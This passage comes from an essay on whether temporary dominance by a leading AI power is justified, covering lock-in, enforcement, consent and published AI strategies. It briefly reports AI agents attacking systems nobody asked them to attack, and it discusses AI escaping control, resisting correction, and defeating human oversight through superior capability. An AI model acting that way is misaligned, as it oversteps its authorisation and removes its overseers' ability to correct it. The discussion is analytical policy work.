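Suppose a dominant power promises to hand over after 20 years, and each year there is a 5 percent chance that it reneges and stays forever. The chance that it keeps its promise is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. Suppose also that temporary rule costs 2 percent of a free future's value and permanent rule costs 40 percent. The expected cost is then

$$0.36\times 2\%+0.64\times 40\%\approx 26\%$$

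In the earlier example, the acceptable loss from domination is at most 9.1 percent if the transition to dominance carries no risk. To keep the expected loss below that limit, the handover must be at least 81 percent likely, which allows a yearly chance of reneging of about 1 percent. If the transition risk is 4 percent, the handover must be 91 percent likely. A shorter term allows a much higher yearly chance of reneging. At 5 percent a year, a promise to leave after four years would just pass if there is no transition risk.

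How likely the handover must be depends heavily on how bad permanent rule would be. A 45 percent chance would be enough if permanent rule reduced a free future's value by only 15 percent, but if it reduced that value by 80 percent, the chance would have to be 91 percent even without transition risk.

These figures assume the danger is over by the time of the handover. If the leader gave way to rivals who resumed their race, some of the old risk would return. A 3 percent chance of catastrophe after the handover would raise the required likelihood from 81 to 88 percent. If that chance were above about 7 percent, even a certain handover would not make the bid worthwhile. Someone proposing temporary dominance therefore has to say what will have changed by the end of it and who will decide that it has, a decision Sulla made himself.

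### Whether AI would make the power permanent

Past rulers who broke their promises still died, and their successors often wanted something different. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that advanced AI could remove this and other causes of change. A ruler might live indefinitely or leave behind an AI with the same goals. People could design the next generation, including its AI members, to approve of the regime. With no rivals left and much better forecasting, few surprises would threaten it. MacAskill is not confident that this will happen, but thinks it fairly likely that events within our lifetimes will shape the very long-term future.

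A regime could become permanent in stages. MacAskill imagines a world government that can secure its position for ten years, uses that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each stage had a 10 percent chance of failing, the regime would have a 48 percent chance of getting through seven stages, which would last 1,270 years. If the chance of failure started at 10 percent and halved with each new stage, the regime would have about a four in five chance of lasting indefinitely. A leader who promised to leave after 20 years would have time to complete the first stage and get halfway through the second.

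A leader who breaks this promise need not be wicked. MacAskill notes that surveillance set up to prevent catastrophes, such as biological attacks, would also help those in power stay there. They might think it reckless to leave because fascists could take over later, and they might find that argument more convincing if their intentions were good.

The obvious objection is that nothing in history has stayed fixed for long. MacAskill answers that a roulette wheel is unpredictable while it spins, but the ball still ends up in one slot. The comparison shows that past change does not guarantee future change. It gives no reason to think that society has a stable state to settle into, and he relies on the technologies to support that claim.

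In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson replies to an earlier version of the argument. He says that only a sudden takeover by one AI could produce lock-in, and he doubts that this will happen. He adds that even a power that ruled the Earth for a very long time would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years, though that would be too late to help its subjects. MacAskill's Forethought essay partly answers the first point. He still expects a very fast intelligence explosion to favour one country or alliance, but he also describes lock-in without a single ruler. Separate countries could each fix their own constitutions, and if defence became much easier than attack, none could overturn another's.

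Lock-in also requires AI systems that keep the goals people give them. If developers cannot build such systems, no ruler can use them to stay in power forever, but this is little reason for optimism because the systems might then escape the ruler's control.

### Ways to make the promise hold

A leading AI power could split control of its strongest systems before it became dominant. Five governments might each hold a cryptographic key, for example, and the systems would shut down unless four of them renewed permission every year. This would stop any one government from prolonging its dominance alone, but it would fail if four of the five preferred ruling the world together to giving up power. Whoever had the computers might also copy the systems without the lock, or threaten the other key holders. The Roman assembly similarly had a legal right to refuse Sulla the dictatorship, but his army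 was in the city when it voted.

Outside inspectors could check whether the leader was giving up its advantage. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers rules on large-scale AI training and concludes that, with some preparation, the main difficulties in checking compliance would be ones that nuclear arms control has managed. The preparations include secure ways to inspect AI chips without exposing their users' secrets. Inspectors might still miss a hidden copy of a model, and they can only report violations. Baruch insisted that punishment "lies at the very heart of our present security system", but nobody could punish a fully dominant power.

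An expiry clause sets a date on which the leader's authority ends. It makes a broken promise obvious, which gives soldiers, officials and other countries a moment to act together. Forethought's *Better Futures* includes "explicitly temporary commitments" among its proposals. But a leader can claim that the danger continues and ask for more time, just as Caesar's supporters could always find reasons for another term. The leader can also use the time before the date to make itself impossible to remove.

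AI systems could enforce the handover. MacAskill describes how developers might train an AI to uphold a constitution and make every military and police system obey it. They would store copies of the original AI and reload them to check that later versions had not drifted. If the constitution ended the leader's authority on a certain day, the leader's army would stop obeying. This could work even against a leader stronger than everyone else combined. But the leader would probably train the systems, and could build in a loophole or a secret loyalty. To detect this, other countries would need to read an AI's goals from its internal workings, which MacAskill says depends on future advances.

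A mistake in the constitution could also be permanent. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* points out that an AI that protects democracy against everyone must also resist being corrected. If its designers badly defined when the danger ends, it might never allow the handover. The methods that would let an AI remove a ruler on time would also let it keep one in place.

The last possibility is to let rivals keep nuclear weapons, chip factories or advanced AI of their own so that they can enforce the promise. This comes closest to the outside enforcer that Fearon's gunslingers lack, and it resembles what made the early Roman dictators give up power. It fails if the leader's advantage grows so large that rivals can no longer enforce the promise. It also preserves some of the danger that dominance was supposed to remove. If leaving rivals armed raised the risk under the dominant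 power from 12 to 15 percent, the handover would have to be 90 percent likely, instead of 81, for dominance to be worth accepting.

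## Who may accept domination on behalf of others

Even if a bid for dominance passed the break-even rule and everyone could rely on the dominant power's promise to step down, somebody would still have to accept the trade for everyone else. People may risk their own freedom, but nearly everyone living under a dominant AI power would have had no part in the decision to create it.

### The dispute of November 2026

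This became a public dispute when Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by Axios, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They argue that once AI is demonstrably better than people at curing diseases or preventing disasters, it would be irrational or even unethical to keep people in charge. Mills also cited Amodei, who said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He also expected that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, objected to any "handover" of society to AI, and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

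Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as saying that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". Amodei distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task such as designing a cancer drug, and accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without changing what they build. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that other Anthropic leaders have supported a handover much more explicitly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*,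 finds the reply consistent with Amodei's other public statements, but thinks that most AI companies dislike the idea of a handover and have no better plan.

Some people in the industry expect AI to rule whether or not anyone wants it to. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this expectation the "silent consensus" and says he despises it, as The Harvard Crimson reported in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). In *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), an employee of a big AI lab says that rule by a benevolent AI is not his preferred outcome but is much better than everyone dying. He presents AI rule as a forecast, but he is helping to build the technology, and the people he expects to live under it have not asked him to build it.

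Better performance by AI is a good reason for people to rely on it, but it doesn't give anyone the right to put others under its control. Supporters of handing over decisions to AI often point to self-driving cars, which people should use once the cars are safer than human drivers. However, a passenger chooses to get into the car and can get out again. A law against human driving would go further by binding people who disagreed, but even then voters could repeal it.

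### What could give someone the right

The philosopher David Estlund objects to rule by experts by asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" One possible answer is that the people being ruled agreed to it. But if a dominant power needed everyone's agreement and one person in a hundred refused, it would rule about 80 million people who had rejected it.

States can agree on their people's behalf, and they have sometimes accepted lasting inequality in return for safety. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, while five kept theirs and promised to negotiate on disarmament. But any member can leave the treaty with three months' notice, and no state could escape a dominant AI power that way.

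Another answer is hypothetical consent, meaning that people would agree if they were reasonable and well informed. Surgeons rely on something like it when they operate on an unconscious patient. But they do so because they cannot ask the patient, and most people can be asked whether they accept domination by an AI power. Ronald Dworkin also objected that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all".

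Philosophers also disagree about what people would accept. John Harsanyi thought that people who did not know what position they would occupy would choose the best average outcome. They would then accept any bid that passed the break-even rule, so their hypothetical agreement would add nothing to the calculation. John Rawls thought they would protect themselves against the worst position, so their choice would depend on whether they considered dying in a catastrophe worse than living under a permanent tyranny.

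A third view is that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, Robert Goodin (2007) argues that this principle implies virtually everyone in the world should vote on virtually everything, since almost any decision might affect anyone. A worldwide vote seems absurd for a town's parking rules, but a bid for world dominance would affect everyone. The principle identifies who should have a say, but not how large a majority it would take to bind the rest.

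On Joseph Raz's service account, set out in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), an authority is legitimate, even without consent, if people would do better, by the reasons they already have, to follow its directives than to rely on their own judgement. For example, a captain entering an unfamiliar harbour should obey the local pilot because both want to avoid the rocks and the pilot knows where they are. Nearly everyone wants to avoid an engineered pandemic, so a body that knew which experiments were dangerous might have this kind of authority over laboratories. But Raz thought that authority has to be justified separately for each subject, so expertise in pathogens would not give anyone the right to set taxes. He also made an exception for matters on which it is more important to decide for oneself than to decide well, and who governs a country is plausibly one of them.

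Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, propose a test for bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO). They argue that an institution can have the right to rule without being fully just, because people disagree about justice and need working institutions to make progress towards it. Their standard includes three substantive criteria:

- minimal moral acceptability, which rules out persistent violations of the least controversial human rights
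- comparative benefit, meaning that the institution does its job better than the available alternatives
- institutional integrity, meaning that what it does matches its stated procedures and goals

They also presume that an institution is illegitimate unless democratic states that respect rights keep consenting to it, and they want outsiders to be able to criticise its goals and get them revised.

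Buchanan and Keohane designed this test for bodies that depend on states' consent and do not try to monopolise force. A dominant AI power would have far more control over people, so it should have to pass at least this test. It would fail the requirement of ongoing consent if member states could not withdraw their consent, and it would fail on comparative benefit if a verified slowdown could reduce catastrophic risk as much.

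### Five candidates

A company has the weakest claim to decide. Its directors answer to its shareholders, and its staff and customers can leave, but nobody else has a say. Lovely (2026) complains in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that nobody voted for the technology AI companies are building, and thinks nobody would given the chance. Outsiders can contest a company's decisions only through governments and courts. Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the "morally binding" commitment AI companies signed at the White House in September leaves audits to their own boards and gives no public authority the power to punish them. A government could authorise a company to seek dominance, but it cannot pass on a right it does not have.

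An elected national government represents its citizens, who can challenge it in court or vote it out. Its supporters may say that it would look after foreigners too. In the 1760s, British politicians similarly argued that Parliament "virtually" represented the American colonists, as it did the many people in Britain who could not vote. Daniel Dulany, a Maryland lawyer, replied that Parliament could hardly oppress voteless people in Britain without hurting the voters who lived among them, whereas a tax on America could save British voters money. The citizens of a dominant democracy would share the world's interest in avoiding catastrophe, so their government might represent foreigners fairly well on that, but they would not share foreigners' interest in avoiding domination. An autocratic government has a weaker claim to decide for others because even its own people cannot easily contest its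 choice.

A coalition of democracies would represent more people. The United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have about 1.1 billion people, roughly one in seven worldwide. Adding India would bring the share to just under a third. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) favours such a coalition if the first AGI project might become a de facto world government. It recommends that the coalition's arrangements be explicitly temporary, and that outsiders receive major benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty.

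Members of the coalition could contest its decisions by withholding money or chipmaking equipment, but most outsiders could not. Buchanan and Keohane warn that relying on the consent of democracies may harm the world's poorest people, because democracies answer to their own voters and tend to be richer than other states. They also doubt that a weak democracy freely consents to the WTO when staying out would be so costly. A small country would have even less choice about joining an AI coalition if staying out meant having no access to superintelligence.

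A body of all states, such as the United Nations General Assembly, would include the most governments, but many of them do not represent their people. Each of the Assembly's 193 members has one vote, so states with less than a tenth of the world's population could form a two-thirds majority. Taiwan has no seat, although the world depends heavily on its chips.

Buchanan and Keohane object that a government that systematically violates its people's rights has no legitimacy to pass on. If every state had to consent, tyrannies would have a veto. They answer the argument that a veto protects weak states by arguing that weak states generally have more to fear from powerful states acting outside institutions than within them. That is a good reason to give all states a hearing and a way to challenge the outcome, even if their votes cannot authorise a ruler.

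A global vote would come closest to giving everyone a say. Buchanan and Keohane think the conditions for global democracy do not exist, because there is no worldwide public that habitually discusses common problems. Even a perfectly run vote would leave a large minority living under a dominant power they had not accepted, about 3.2 billion people if 60 percent of the world accepted it. On the view that non-domination is a constraint, each person has their own claim against being dominated, and a majority cannot waive it for the others.

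Whoever writes a referendum question can do much to decide the result. Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte seized power in France in December 1851. Within three weeks, after arresting many of his opponents, he asked voters to approve, and by the official count about 92 percent did. He later made himself emperor. France removed him only after the Prussians had captured him in 1870, and no foreign army could defeat a dominant AI power in the same way.

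A citizens' assembly might deliberate better than a mass electorate. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) propose an assembly to help pace AI development that would reflect humanity's diversity and be independent of AI labs and national governments. They explicitly reject the idea that this requires a single world power. A small assembly could leave large groups unrepresented. If a lottery drew 100 members from the whole world, a group of 80 million people would have a 37 percent chance of getting no seat, while with 1,000 members it would almost certainly get at least one. Because people who were not selected could not vote the members out, such an assembly is better suited to recommending limits on AI than to accepting domination on everyone's behalf.

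### Consent that nobody can withdraw

Even a unanimous vote might not be enough to justify permanent rule. In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau considers a people that gives itself to a king in return for peace. He replies that "tranquillity is found also in dungeons," and that the Greeks in the Cyclops's cave lived peacefully while they waited to be eaten. He argues that an agreement to obey someone without limit is void, because a ruler who can demand everything owes nothing in return. A supporter of a dominant AI power can answer that it offers survival as well as peace, and that people might reasonably stay in a cave if they would certainly die outside. But the Greeks were not safe in the cave either, and a people that gave up all means of resistance would have no protection if its ruler changed.

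John Stuart Mill reached a similar conclusion about individuals. In *On Liberty* (1859), he defends people's right to make choices that harm only themselves, but he would not let anyone sell themselves into slavery. "It is not freedom, to be allowed to alienate his freedom," he writes, reasoning that society respects people's choices for the sake of their freedom, which this choice would end.

People can validly consent to some irreversible losses. A patient may agree to an amputation that will save their life, but this doesn't give the surgeon control over everything the patient does afterwards. Similarly, a people might validly agree to destroy its most advanced AI chips, even if it could never rebuild them, but still be unable to validly accept a permanent ruler over all its affairs. Mill's argument is also much weaker if nearly everyone would otherwise die, because the dead cannot use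 their freedom either. It remains a strong objection to accepting permanent domination for a modest cut in risk.

A valid agreement would still bind only those who made it. Rousseau argued that even if people could give themselves away, they could not give away their children. At current birth rates, about 2.6 billion people would be born during 20 years of supposedly temporary rule. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson calculated from mortality tables that half of all living adults would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that every constitution should expire after that time. James Madison replied that later generations inherit benefits as well as burdens, and that people who leave a law in place tacitly accept it. But leaving a law in place shows acceptance only if people could change it, which they could not do under lock-in.

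Future people raise a further difficulty, which Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. If humanity would otherwise have died out, people born under a dominant power would owe their existence to it, so they could not easily complain that it had made them worse off. They could still complain that it ruled them without giving them a say. A child conceived to be a servant would have a similar complaint, even if glad to be alive.

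### A ruler that people cannot understand

If the ruler were a superintelligence, people might keep a formal right to object but be unable to tell when to use it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, a paper from April, applies six standards to an imagined AI authority. It has a limited task, such as checking compliance with a treaty. It sincerely tries to do its job, humans can override it, and they must periodically renew its mandate. Rost nevertheless finds failures on four standards that would persist however people designed it:

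- Legitimacy: citizens could not judge the reasons for its decisions, because following them would be beyond human ability.
- Non-domination: it would be able to interfere at will, since an override is useless if people cannot enforce it against a more capable system.
- Subsidiarity, the principle that decisions should stay at the lowest level able to handle them: because it would do almost everything better, people would keep giving it more to do.
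- Resilience: everyone would depend on one system, so its failure could be catastrophic.

The other two standards are accountability and corrigibility, which means people can correct the system or shut it down. Rost thinks the AI fails these standards at least partly because of current technical limits.

Rost compares the AI with a central bank. Legislators may not follow all of the bank's reasoning, but they can question its governor, see whether prices are stable and appoint somebody else, and when one of these checks is weak the others still work. But if an AI were far more capable than all its overseers, the checks would fail together, because each requires people who can evaluate what the AI is doing. Raz's service account has the same problem, since people would need to assess the AI's record and the AI could influence the measures they used. Foreigners might be equally unable to judge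 the decisions of a human government that relied on such an AI.

Better design might fix two of the four failures. Several AI systems could check one another, and independent reviewers could enforce limits on the authority's tasks. The European Union's experience suggests that such limits need to be binding. In 2012 twelve national parliaments objected that a proposed law on collective action by workers took over decisions that belonged to member states. The European Commission withdrew the proposal, but the objections did not oblige it to, and it said it had acted because the law lacked support among governments. Rost thinks the other two failures, of legitimacy and non-domination, need new political theory rather than better institutions.

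One objection is that Rost decided the result in advance by applying standards from democratic theory to something nobody can understand. Rost replies that the same standards give mixed results for courts, central banks and other existing institutions. This shows that an institution can meet them, but the AI's lack of legitimacy still follows almost directly from how Rost defines the AI. The AI might be legitimate for some tasks. People can check that a vaccine works without following the reasoning that produced it, and Rost suggests confining such an authority to areas where people can judge it by results. They could not judge a permanent settlement of the world's affairs this way until it was too late to change it.

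### Acting before anyone can agree

The usual argument for going ahead without consent is that there is no time to ask. Locke allowed rulers to break the law in emergencies, for instance by pulling down an innocent man's house to stop a fire next door from spreading. If a rival were about to release a dangerous AI system, a government might likewise disable the rival's data centre and explain itself afterwards.

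This is a reasonable defence of a single urgent act, but a bid for dominance usually takes years to build, which leaves time to consult others. Asking for approval afterwards would not help much, since people could no longer safely refuse. Rost cites John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino, who find that emergency arrangements tend to have stronger mechanisms for granting power than for getting it back.

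The emergency argument also lets every would-be rescuer decide whether there is an emergency. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show why this is dangerous even if all of them care only about the common good and so lack the self-interested bias discussed earlier. When several agents can each act alone, the one that does is likely to be the one that most overestimates the benefits of acting. The action therefore happens more often than it should, an effect they call the unilateralist's curse.

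Suppose two governments and three companies could each make a bid for dominance, and any such bid would do more harm than good. Each has an independent 20 percent chance of wrongly concluding that a bid would do more good than harm. If each acts on its own judgement, the chance that at least one makes a bid is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. If at least three of the five must agree before any of them can bid, the chance falls to about 6 percent.

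Now suppose that a bid would do more good than harm, and that each of the five has an 80 percent chance of recognising this. A majority would approve it about 94 percent of the time, but all five would agree only 33 percent of the time. Majority approval prevents most of the harmful bids and permits most of the good ones, while giving each of the five a veto blocks two-thirds of the good ones. Majority approval offers much less protection if all five rely on the same mistaken forecast. A majority of five would-be rulers also has no mandate from everyone else.

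Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity" that would discourage agents from acting alone. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues against the principle, saying that even its proposers concede that history does not clearly support it. People who defied a consensus have often done much good, for instance by publishing unpopular scientific findings. But others could still dispute those findings, whereas nobody could undo a successful bid for dominance.

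*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse does not apply to every agent. An agent that understands the curse can treat the others' restraint as evidence against acting. If a bid seemed equally likely to be good or bad at the outset, and the five judges were as reliable as in the example, a judge who favoured it while the other four opposed it should put its chance of being good at only about 1.5 percent.

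Governments could make the emergency argument less plausible by deciding in advance when to consult one another. In January 2026 Forethought published a proposal by MacAskill for a global convention at the start of an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI would rapidly speed up technological progress. A panel of experts would use technical and economic benchmarks to decide when the explosion had started. The United States would commit beforehand to pausing frontier AI development for a month at that point. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not steal AI models. The participating countries would draft treaties on issues such as further AI development, new weapons, resources in space, and how to protect democracy once machines could replace soldiers and police.

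The timing is the best part of the plan. The convention would meet while other countries could still withhold essential equipment or threaten retaliation, so the United States would have reason to listen to them. The United States should also be able to pause for a month without losing its lead if American companies stay several months ahead. MacAskill admits that the plan would not work if AI progress took only days or weeks. Both the proposal and his note on world government are unfinished.

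The convention would give other countries a hearing but much less power than the United States, which MacAskill thinks would probably still be "calling the shots". He considers giving them more power, but thinks this would make the plan much less feasible. He also considers the objection that the treaties would be worthless if the United States soon became strong enough to ignore them. He replies that it might choose to honour them anyway, or that the delegates could agree to carry out further AI development through an international project. Only the international project would give the rest of the world any control, and the delegates would have to agree to it before the pause ended.

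## How published AI strategies treat domination and catastrophe

Few published AI strategies mention non-domination by name, but each implies a view of it. Five questions help to work out what that view is:

- Which catastrophe do its proponents fear most?
- Who would end up with unchecked power?
- What cost do they assign to that power?
- How would the dominance end?
- Who decides?

### Strategies built on a lead

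Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He thought superintelligence might arrive before the end of the decade and would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and he feared above all that the Chinese government would get it first. He expected the US government to take over AI development by 2027 or 2028, and wanted it to bring in allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea. He dismissed a safety treaty between racing rivals as fanciful. But once America was clearly going to win, he thought, it could offer to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with China and leave China's internal affairs alone if China accepted limits on its own AI.

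Aschenbrenner treats Chinese dominance as an enormous harm but doesn't count American dominance over foreigners as a harm. He wants America to promise to leave China alone, but it would make that promise when nobody could enforce it, so China would depend on American goodwill. His best argument is that if superintelligence is decisive and somebody is about to build it, some country will dominate anyway, and one with courts and elections is better than one without. This argument depends on a close rival that wants to dominate, and there is little evidence that China's leaders are racing to do so. Aschenbrenner has since started a fund that invests in AI.

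In October 2024 Dario Amodei proposed a broader alliance in *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply of chips, keep them from its adversaries and build up military superiority. It would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its strategy, until even its adversaries preferred the same bargain to competing with a "superior foe". Amodei said the advantage might be only temporary but hoped it could last, and wrote of an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. (The United States was at war for much of the next two decades.)

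By January 2026 Dario Amodei had become more worried about the coalition of democracies. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he still wants it to achieve "predominance in powerful AI" so that it can contain autocracies. But he ranks democracies with advanced AI second among the groups that might use AI to seize power, behind the Chinese Communist Party. He ranks AI companies fourth, which he finds "somewhat awkward" to say as the head of one. He calls mass surveillance and mass propaganda by a democracy against its own people "bright red lines", so here he treats freedom from domination as a constraint. He is less strict about autonomous weapons because democracies may need them for defence, but he worries that too few people would have their "fingers on the button".

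Amodei's proposals protect foreigners less than citizens. He proposes an international norm that would treat the worst uses of AI, including some attacks with autonomous weapons, as crimes against humanity. Yet he says that if one country's military had the most powerful AI and others had nothing comparable, a war between them would be like one "between humans and mice". A coalition with predominance in AI would put India and Brazil on the weaker side of such an imbalance, with only the norm to protect them.

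Amodei admits to a "genuine tension" between building AI carefully and keeping democracies ahead of autocracies. He accepts some extra risk of losing control of AI so that democracies do not fall under an autocracy's power, which reverses the usual trade of accepting domination to lower the risk of catastrophe. To reduce that extra risk, he would deny chips to autocracies and let democracies "spend" the time gained on safety.

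Amodei decided in September that AI companies had to slow down, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up AI research, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But American models have led Chinese ones by only about seven months on average, so a year's delay by American companies alone would eliminate the lead. His plan can therefore work only if China slows down too. Export controls or an agreement with Beijing might achieve this. Chinese developers might also slow down without either if they rely heavily on copying American models.

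In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He proposes a law with speed limits to keep AI from completely taking over its own improvement. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). Six weeks is about a fifth of the average American lead.

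Some critics reject Amodei's premise about China. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* points out that he himself expects the Chinese people to suffer most from their government's AI, and argues that a government can be authoritarian at home without threatening anyone abroad. This is a fair point about China's intentions, but on the republican view, unchecked power over other countries is domination whatever its holder intends, and that also applies to a coalition of democracies.

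Others object to the coalition's limited membership. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* calls the approach in his June essay "Cold War logic in AI clothing". Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that if the risks are as great as Amodei says, a single coalition cannot govern them. It proposes a body with wider legitimacy, working with the United Nations, to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. Amodei's strongest reply is that autocracies would keep building if democracies stopped, and that nobody has a way to make them stop. If he is right, restraint by democracies alone could lead to people losing their freedom without becoming safer.

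The US government openly seeks dominance in AI. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio set out to achieve President Trump's "vision of global AI dominance" and declare that the race is "America's to win". They want American companies to sell chips, models and software to willing allies so that those countries do not turn to China. The plan also includes tests for dangerous capabilities and research on controlling AI, but it is mostly about winning. Because dominance is its goal, the plan does not discuss the drawbacks of dominance or set an end date for it.

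The best defence of this policy is that "dominance" may mean only a large market share. Customers can change suppliers, and countries that ran their offices on American software for decades did not come under American rule. This is reassuring as long as Chinese models and freely available ones are nearly as good. It would be much less reassuring if American AI pulled far ahead, because Washington's chip controls show that the US government is willing to cut off a country it distrusts.

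Washington's later actions have not changed this aim. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the September accord with AI companies as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That month the White House also took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

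### Strategies built on balance or shared control

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang deny that the world has to accept domination by one power in order to be safe. They think a bid for an AI monopoly would put everyone in danger, because rivals would try to stop it and the leader might lose control of what it built. They propose that rivals deter such bids by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Sabotage could mean hacking a training run or, as a last resort, bombing a data centre. They also want to keep AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and want the United States to make more of its own chips.

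This kind of deterrence has the advantage of not requiring anyone to trust a promise or work out which country would rule most kindly. However, it protects only states that can carry out the threat. China could sabotage an American data centre, but Kenya could not. If the great powers also decided who else may have advanced AI, weaker countries would be subject to the will of a few states instead of one. Hendrycks and his co-authors do not explicitly weigh this drawback. The arrangement also has no natural end, since it must last as long as anyone could build a decisive system.

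China's government presents its proposals as a defence of weaker states. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, says all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". It opposes technological monopolies and exclusive groups that hold other countries back, and says AI should stay under human control. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. China also wants the United Nations to play the central role in governing AI.

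These proposals come close to treating non-domination as a constraint between states, and they defend outsiders whom most American plans neglect. But they don't count a government's domination of its own people as a harm, and they include the phrase "social system" partly to stop foreigners from objecting to it. If every government used AI to make itself impossible to remove, the world could contain nearly two hundred permanent tyrannies and still satisfy the principle of equal rights for states. China also has an obvious interest in a rule against monopolies while it is behind. That doesn't make the rule wrong, but China's commitment to it would really be tested if China took the lead.

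MacAskill proposes deliberately creating a monopoly and dividing control of it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out his plan for a coalition of democracies to build AGI, and then superintelligence, together. The paper, like his note on world government, is unfinished. In rough order of importance, he wants the project to be politically feasible, to have at least a short monopoly so that it can slow down at dangerous moments without being overtaken, and to prevent any single country from controlling superintelligence. He therefore gives non-domination a good deal of weight, but less than feasibility and a monopoly.

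The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Together they have about 9 percent of the world's population. MacAskill chose them because they already share secrets or make essential parts of the chip supply chain. He concedes that the group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population".

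The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, enough to settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what goals to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The United States could therefore block any major decision, as could any four other founders together. MacAskill would also let companies buy non-voting shares. If companies bought all the shares set aside for later members, the United States would own 52 of the 77 percent that carry votes. Counting only voting shares, that is 67.5 percent, just over two-thirds, so the consent of the other founders would be the only remaining check on it.

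MacAskill adds physical safeguards in case America tries to take over. The leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres, and nobody could decrypt the models unless six founders agreed. But half the computing power would be in America, so the other founders would have to use the switches before American forces disabled them.

The project would also fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. This would bring AGI sooner, but MacAskill would "gladly trade" that time for a lead big enough to let the project stop and start. Members would give up frontier training outside the project. Non-member countries that also gave up frontier training would get a share of the profits and a promise that nobody would use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all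 AI-related trade.

The treaty would be temporary, and members would have to agree on a permanent arrangement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. MacAskill's model is Intelsat, the international satellite organisation that began in 1964 with about 61 percent American ownership. Under its permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, no member could cast more than 40 percent of the votes. This precedent is encouraging because the United States gave up majority control. But the United States needed other countries' ground stations to make the satellites useful, and five years after AGI it might not need anything from other countries.

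MacAskill's best defence of his plan is that the likely alternative is worse. If America would otherwise build superintelligence alone, giving eight allies real vetoes would be a considerable improvement. The plan is harder to justify if the alternative is several well-regulated companies, and MacAskill says concentration of power is one of his main reservations about it.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Nick Bostrom proposes sharing control through the stock market. One or more private companies would develop AGI under government regulation, and people all over the world could buy shares in them. Foreign governments could receive further guarantees. The proposal requires no new world institution, and the companies already exist. Anthropic moved a little closer to this model in June, when it filed a draft for selling shares to the public, according to The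 Decoder.

Foreign shareholders would gain from a company's success and would have less reason to sabotage it. But a share of the profits is a weak check on power, especially for people who can't afford shares. The poorest half of humanity owns about 2 percent of the world's wealth, so if people bought shares in proportion to their wealth, that half would have about 2 percent of the votes. The company's home government could also seize its AI, leaving foreigners with shares but no control. Bostrom's plan makes dominance less harmful to outsiders by paying them, and it works best as a quick improvement on companies with few owners. In his later paper on the timing of superintelligence, he favours moving quickly and perhaps pausing briefly near the end, which leaves little time to set up anything more ambitious.

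### Strategies that slow everyone down

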